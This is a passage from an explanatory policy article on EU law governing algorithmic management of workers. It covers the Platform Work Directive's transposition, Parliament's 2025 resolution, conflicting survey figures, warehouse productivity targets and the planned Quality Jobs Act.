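Human oversight is supposed to reveal whether the face check fails more often for people with darker skin. The platform must evaluate how individual automated decisions affect people, including whether they are treated equally, at least every two years and with workers' representatives involved. The staff responsible need the authority to override the software, and the directive protects them from dismissal for doing so. If they find a high risk of discrimination, the platform has to act, but a biased system could still run for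 most of two years before anyone evaluates it.

### Which rights cover the self-employed

Self-employed couriers benefit from the data bans, the information duties, human oversight and the rule that a person must decide on suspension. Their rights to an explanation and a review are less certain. Article 11 excludes "business users", which a 2019 EU regulation defines as including self-employed people who offer services to consumers through an online intermediary. That regulation has its own rules on giving reasons and handling complaints, but not the directive's two-week limit. Couriers and platforms may well disagree about who counts as a business user.

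Some protections apply only to employees. Platforms must assess the risks that automated systems pose to employees' safety and mental health, and may not use the systems to put undue pressure on them. They must also inform and consult employees' representatives before introducing such systems or changing them substantially. A self-employed courier whose app sets dangerous delivery times would have to establish that she is really an employee before these protections applied to her. The presumption of employment therefore matters for algorithmic management as well as for wages and holidays.

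### Four countries out of 27

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the directive in place, while Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status. Spain missed the deadline despite its earlier law on riders.

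Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft by the day before the deadline, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. They and Haász put the number of platform workers at about 43 million. In 2021 the Commission forecast the same figure for 2025, so it may not be an actual count.

On deadline day the Commission urged governments to transpose the directive "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). It can take late governments to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for delays in transposing a directive on whistleblowers. Until their governments act, most couriers have to rely on data protection law and any existing national rules.

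The laws that arrive late may also be weak. In *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, Stawiska (2026) reports that unions warn some governments plan to use the occasion to weaken existing labour law. In a March 2026 manual for national unions, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) had already insisted that the presumption of employment was "not up for renegotiation" and warned against procedural hurdles that would leave workers with rights only on paper. Governments have plenty of room to create such hurdles because the directive lets each of them define the facts that trigger the presumption.

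## The call for a directive covering all workers

The Platform Work Directive does not cover supermarket cashiers or warehouse pickers, even in the four countries that transposed it on time. The Socialists and Democrats want binding rules for these workers too. Estelle Ceulemans, a Belgian MEP and the group's employment spokesperson, argued for them in October 2026, after the Employment Committee visited Amazon warehouses. In the S&D Group press release *S&Ds*, she said workers faced "increasingly excessive productivity targets" and punishment for missing them, and that digital surveillance made both worse. She wanted the EU's planned law on working conditions, the Quality Jobs Act, to regulate algorithmic management.

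Gálvez asked for specific labour legislation in 2020, and Parliament formally asked for such a law five years later. Ceulemans was speaking for the group, so her words do not establish Gálvez's views on the details. Publications by FEPS, the think tank where Gálvez is vice-president, do not establish them either.

### Parliament's resolution of December 2025

On 17 December 2025 Parliament adopted a legislative initiative report on algorithmic management. The rapporteur was Andrzej Buła, a Polish member of the centre-right European People's Party. The Employment Committee had backed his report by 41 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions. Gálvez no longer belongs to that committee, so its vote is not evidence of her position.

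Parliament wanted the law to apply to every worker and employer in the EU, including people hired through an intermediary. The European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) takes its definition of algorithmic management from the Platform Work Directive, so the rules would cover simple programs as well as AI. But Parliament also wrote that workplace technology should be "meticulously overseen rather than restrained", which is milder than Ceulemans's language. It wanted the Commission to assess the effects on competitiveness and small firms first and base any proposal on the result, which gives the Commission a defensible reason to propose less than Parliament wants.

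The annex sets out what the law should contain. Employers would have to tell workers in writing which systems they use or plan to use, what the systems decide or help to decide, what data they collect and how people oversee them. Workers would get this information by their first day, before any change that substantially affects their working conditions, and whenever they ask.

Job applicants would be told about automated decision-making systems when they apply. This would fix one weakness of the 2020 opinion, because the accountant whom the software ranked 212th would know about the software before the job was filled.

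Parliament also wanted a person to take every decision on hiring, dismissal, contract renewal, pay changes and discipline, and to review such decisions on request. Workers would be able to demand a spoken or written explanation of decisions on matters such as shifts, tasks and performance ratings. Employers would have to provide it "in reasonable time", which is vaguer than the deadlines for platforms.

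The list of prohibited practices covers emotional and neurological states, private communications, off-duty tracking and predictions about whether someone will join a union. Some of the bans are drafted too broadly. Parliament asked for a ban on any processing of workers' biometric data, which, read literally, would outlaw a fingerprint lock on a laboratory door and even the face checks that the Platform Work Directive permits. The annex also bans processing the General Data Protection Regulation's sensitive categories of data, which include health. Employers need some health data to administer sick pay, so the Commission would have to add exceptions or limit this ban to algorithmic management systems.

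Parliament left out data ownership, its largest omission from what Gálvez had called for in 2020. It asked only for tools that help workers use their existing rights to see and move their data. Workers lose little from this omission, because ownership was the least workable of her demands.

### Three meanings of 42%

How many people such a law would affect depends on the survey, and the figure of 42% has caused particular confusion.

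Algorithmic management affects 42.3% of EU workers, from 27% in Greece to 70% in Denmark, according to *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, a study for Parliament by De Micheli, Dente and colleagues (2025). These figures come from the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey. Parliament's resolution cites two narrower results from the same survey: a computer program monitors the performance of 26.5% of workers, and a computer system allocates tasks to 27.4%. The 42.3% figure probably counts people exposed to at least one form of algorithmic management.

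The figure for employers comes from a Eurobarometer survey that the Commission published in October 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports that 42% of the small, medium-sized and somewhat larger "mid-cap" companies surveyed use AI or algorithmic management. This covers far more than managing staff, and the most common use was customer service. Only 36% of the companies using these tools monitored performance or productivity with them, or about 15% of all the companies surveyed.

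The summary above *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) contrasts employers' distrust of AI for staffing decisions with the 42% who "already use it". A reader could easily conclude that 42% use AI for such decisions, which the survey did not find. Parliament's resolution contains a third, unrelated 42% figure, the share of workers who say they need better AI skills.

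Other surveys give very different totals:

| Survey | Who answered | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Working Conditions Survey, 2024 | Workers | Exposure to algorithmic management | 42.3% |
| Joint Research Centre, 2024–2025 | More than 70,000 workers | Systems that allocate tasks or assess performance | About 25% |
| Survey of Enterprises on New and Emerging Risks, 2024 | Firms | Use of algorithmic management | 14.5% |
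| Eurobarometer, October 2026 | Small, medium-sized and mid-cap firms | Use of AI or algorithmic management for any purpose | 42% |

Digital Watch's *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI* also reports that 37% of the workers surveyed by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's own research body, had their hours tracked. Parliament put the share of companies using algorithmic management at between one quarter and 80%. The lower figure comes from a Commission study of March 2025. The higher one probably comes from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which asked managers in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Japan and the United States about a broad range of software.

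The estimates vary mostly because the surveys use different definitions, so a shop that uses a rota program counts in one survey and not in another. Surveys of workers are the best guide to how many people a law on monitoring and decisions about staff would affect, and they suggest between a quarter and two-fifths of EU workers. De Micheli and colleagues estimate that exposure could rise from 42.3% to 55.5% in the medium term.

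### A target that keeps rising

At the end of October 2026, seven members of the Employment Committee, led by Li Andersson of the Left group, visited two Amazon warehouses in Germany and one in Poland. Workers told them that opaque algorithms kept raising what the company expected of them, according to The Brussels Times' *Amazon warehouse visit highlights need for EU workplace AI rules, says MEP* (2026). "The faster you work, you are rewarded with having to work even faster," Andersson told the newspaper.

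Amazon's management denied monitoring individual employees. A spokesperson also told the newspaper that the company was proud of its working conditions and dealt constructively every day with works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees. The delegation's report described a stark gap between the two accounts.

Walking through three buildings, the members could see that the work was physically demanding and that automation had sped it up, but they could not see how software set the targets. On that point the report relies on testimony. Andersson's own article with Johannes Anttila, *In Europe, Too, Amazon’s Warehouses Are a Dystopia* (Jacobin, 2026), describes the same visit, so it is not independent confirmation. But Amazon's denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 case in Hanover, which concerned minute-by-minute performance data on individual employees at its warehouse in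 Winsen. Amazon may have changed its practice since, or may mean something narrower by "monitoring".

If a large warehouse raises a picker's target from 100 items an hour to 110 because her colleagues have become faster, she can ask for her scan records under present law. She probably cannot contest the new target as an automated decision, since a higher target alone may not affect her significantly enough. The AI Act will not help her before December 2027. Even then it may not, because a program that averages her colleagues' speeds may not count as AI.

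Safety law is more promising. Employers must already protect workers from health risks, including stress, and labour inspectors can intervene. But no EU rule outside platform work specifically addresses software that sets the pace of work. EU law also requires larger employers to consult workers' representatives on decisions likely to change substantially how work is organised, but an employer could argue that adjusting a target is just routine.

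The resolution would rule out that argument by requiring consultation on any new or updated system that directly affects evaluation, pay, tasks or working time, including on workload and intensity. The picker would learn in general terms how the system works, and could ask for an explanation if she received a poor rating. If she faced a warning for missing the target, a person would have to decide on it. Her employer would also have to assess whether the system puts undue pressure on staff, and she or her representatives could request a review of the whole system if it threatened their health.

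None of this would necessarily lower the target. Parliament proposed neither a limit on the pace of work nor a right to refuse an unreasonable pace. An employer could inform, consult and assess, and still keep the target at 110. The worker's position would improve mainly if a representative or inspector used the new information to press for a change.

### Whether existing law is enough

According to Pape's *Towards a quality jobs act*, BusinessEurope, the main European employers' organisation, considers job quality in Europe generally good and warns that excessive regulation could harm competitiveness. A case for waiting that is more specific to software is that data protection, safety, equality and consultation law already apply to it, while the AI Act's main workplace duties have not started. Legislators cannot yet know what gaps those duties will leave, and 49% of the companies in the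 October survey already named legal uncertainty as an obstacle to using these tools.

The OECD's survey offers some support for this view. Stan (2026), in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*, reports that 67% of US firms use software to sanction workers, compared with 4% in Europe, and attributes the difference to law. If that is right, European rules already prevent much of what Ceulemans fears. But a comparison between continents cannot separate the effect of data protection law from the effects of stronger unions or stricter rules on dismissal. Stan also reports that most of the tools are not AI, so the AI Act would not cover them even once it fully applies.

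The labour lawyers Aloisi and De Stefano argue that the problem is the purpose of data protection law. A system can handle personal data lawfully and still set unreasonable targets or unfair shifts. De Micheli and colleagues add that the AI Act's assessments of effects on fundamental rights largely exclude private employers, and that enforcement is split between data protection, labour, safety and market authorities that barely coordinate.

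Authorities applying the same EU regulation disagree even on monitoring, where data protection law is most relevant. In the Winsen case, the Hanover court allowed Amazon's data collection after the regional regulator had tried to stop it. Later that year, France's data protection authority fined Amazon's French warehouse business for scanner monitoring that it considered excessive, a decision the company contested. Pape also notes that the regulation is open to interpretation on which forms of employee monitoring it permits.

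In the October survey, companies described only 2% of decisions as fully automated. An employer might argue from this that people are still in charge, but supporters of a directive could also use the figure, because it would leave most decisions outside Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation.

The unions and labour lawyers have the better argument on the law, because the gaps are visible in the texts. The evidence of harm is less dramatic than the accounts from Amazon. Aloisi and De Stefano cite a study by Eurofound, an EU agency, in which algorithmic performance monitoring was associated with more strain, exhaustion and conflict between work and family. This could be partly because employers monitor stressful jobs more. De Micheli and colleagues predict that wider exposure without new rules would raise stress only slightly but measurably reduce autonomy, rest and work-life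 balance. A small average effect can still hide serious harm in warehouses, particularly as highly educated and permanent staff are more exposed than others in De Micheli and colleagues' survey data.

### Consultation or collective bargaining

Parliament chose consultation over collective bargaining, which requires an agreement. An employer that consults must hear the workers' representatives but can still decide alone. Under a 2002 directive that governs this consultation, the two sides must aim for agreement on major changes to work organisation but do not have to reach one. Parliament left countries free to let unions and employers negotiate more.

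Aloisi and De Stefano think this is too little. They argue that workers who hear about a system shortly before it is installed have no real influence, so bargaining should cover its design and introduction. Research on British call centres supports their complaint about timing. In *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, Pannini and Benassi (2026) found that companies often consulted representatives only after deciding to adopt AI, and gave them little say over its use in pay or discipline. Union representatives said that automated scores of a caller's or worker's sentiment could change variable pay by up to 40%. Workers felt less negative about the tools where they could challenge scores and managers could correct mistakes.

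Aloisi and De Stefano also cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, in which consulting workers preserved the productivity gains from new technology and improved job quality. This is useful evidence against the claim that involving workers slows innovation. But three firms are a small sample, and the result favours consultation, so it does not show that bargaining works better. Germany is also an unusual place to test consultation, because its works councils, unlike Poland's, have a legal right to co-decide on technology that can monitor staff. German managers therefore consult workers knowing that the works council can often refuse.

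A duty to bargain would be hard to put into practice because many workers have no union and the EU has little power to legislate on pay or strikes. A legal minimum for everyone, with bargaining on top where unions exist, would give workers without a union some protection. Parliament's text allows this, but the 2002 directive applies only to companies with at least 50 employees or sites with at least 20, depending on the country. A worker in a firm of ten would have individual rights, but the employer would not have to consult anyone.

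### What it would cost a small firm

A café owner with ten staff who buys a scheduling app would have to explain how it works, assess its risks and make sure a competent person can overrule it, although she did not write the software and probably cannot inspect how it works. A supermarket chain can spread the same work over thousands of employees. Even before any new law, half of the companies in the October survey named high investment costs as an obstacle to using AI or algorithmic management, and 48% named a lack of expertise.

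Parliament responded by asking for duties proportionate to an employer's size, its technology and the risk, along with guidance for small firms. Exempting small firms altogether would be simpler but would leave out 99% of EU businesses, and an unfair roster can harm a worker in a café as well as in a warehouse. It would be better to make vendors supply a standard explanation and risk assessment with each product. Aloisi and De Stefano want vendors to be accountable for flawed systems while employers remain responsible for using them. Parliament's annex gives vendors no duties, which is an odd omission given Parliament's concern for small firms.

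De Micheli and colleagues expect compliance costs but think a single EU law would partly offset them by sparing companies a different set of rules in each country. This would save money for a retailer operating in twelve countries, but hardly any for a café operating in only one.

### A chapter of the Quality Jobs Act

De Micheli and colleagues compared three policy options. They found that a non-binding recommendation would improve protection very little, and that amending several existing directives would create legal complexity and costs even for companies that do not use algorithmic management. They favoured a new law on algorithmic management, which would be better targeted and give companies the most legal certainty.

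The Commission is instead preparing a Quality Jobs Act that covers algorithmic management, health and safety, subcontracting, economic transitions and enforcement. It opened a second round of consultation with the social partners in July 2026 (European Commission, *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act*, 2026). According to DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act*, the Commission had not confirmed whether the Act would be one directive or several. Aloisi and De Stefano expect the Act to include a chapter on algorithmic management.

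A chapter on algorithms could benefit from being in the same Act as rules on safety, since a rising warehouse target is a safety problem as well as a software problem. But governments that dislike the subcontracting rules might hold up the whole Act, or accept those rules in return for weaker ones on algorithms. A separate directive would avoid such trades, but governments could block it more easily, as they nearly did with the Platform Work Directive.

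Whether the rules bind employers matters more than which law contains them. ETUC called for binding legislation on algorithmic management in January 2026. In July it criticised the Commission for still listing non-legislative options, in a statement published by industriAll Europe, the manufacturing unions' federation. Ceulemans also treats the Quality Jobs Act as the place for binding rules, so her group does not seem to insist on a separate directive.

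The Commission had not adopted the Act by early December 2026, and The Brussels Times expects it to do so on 15 December. Parliament and the Council would then have to agree on a text. The Platform Work Directive took almost three years from proposal to adoption, and governments had another two years to transpose it. At that pace, workers would have the new rights in late 2031.
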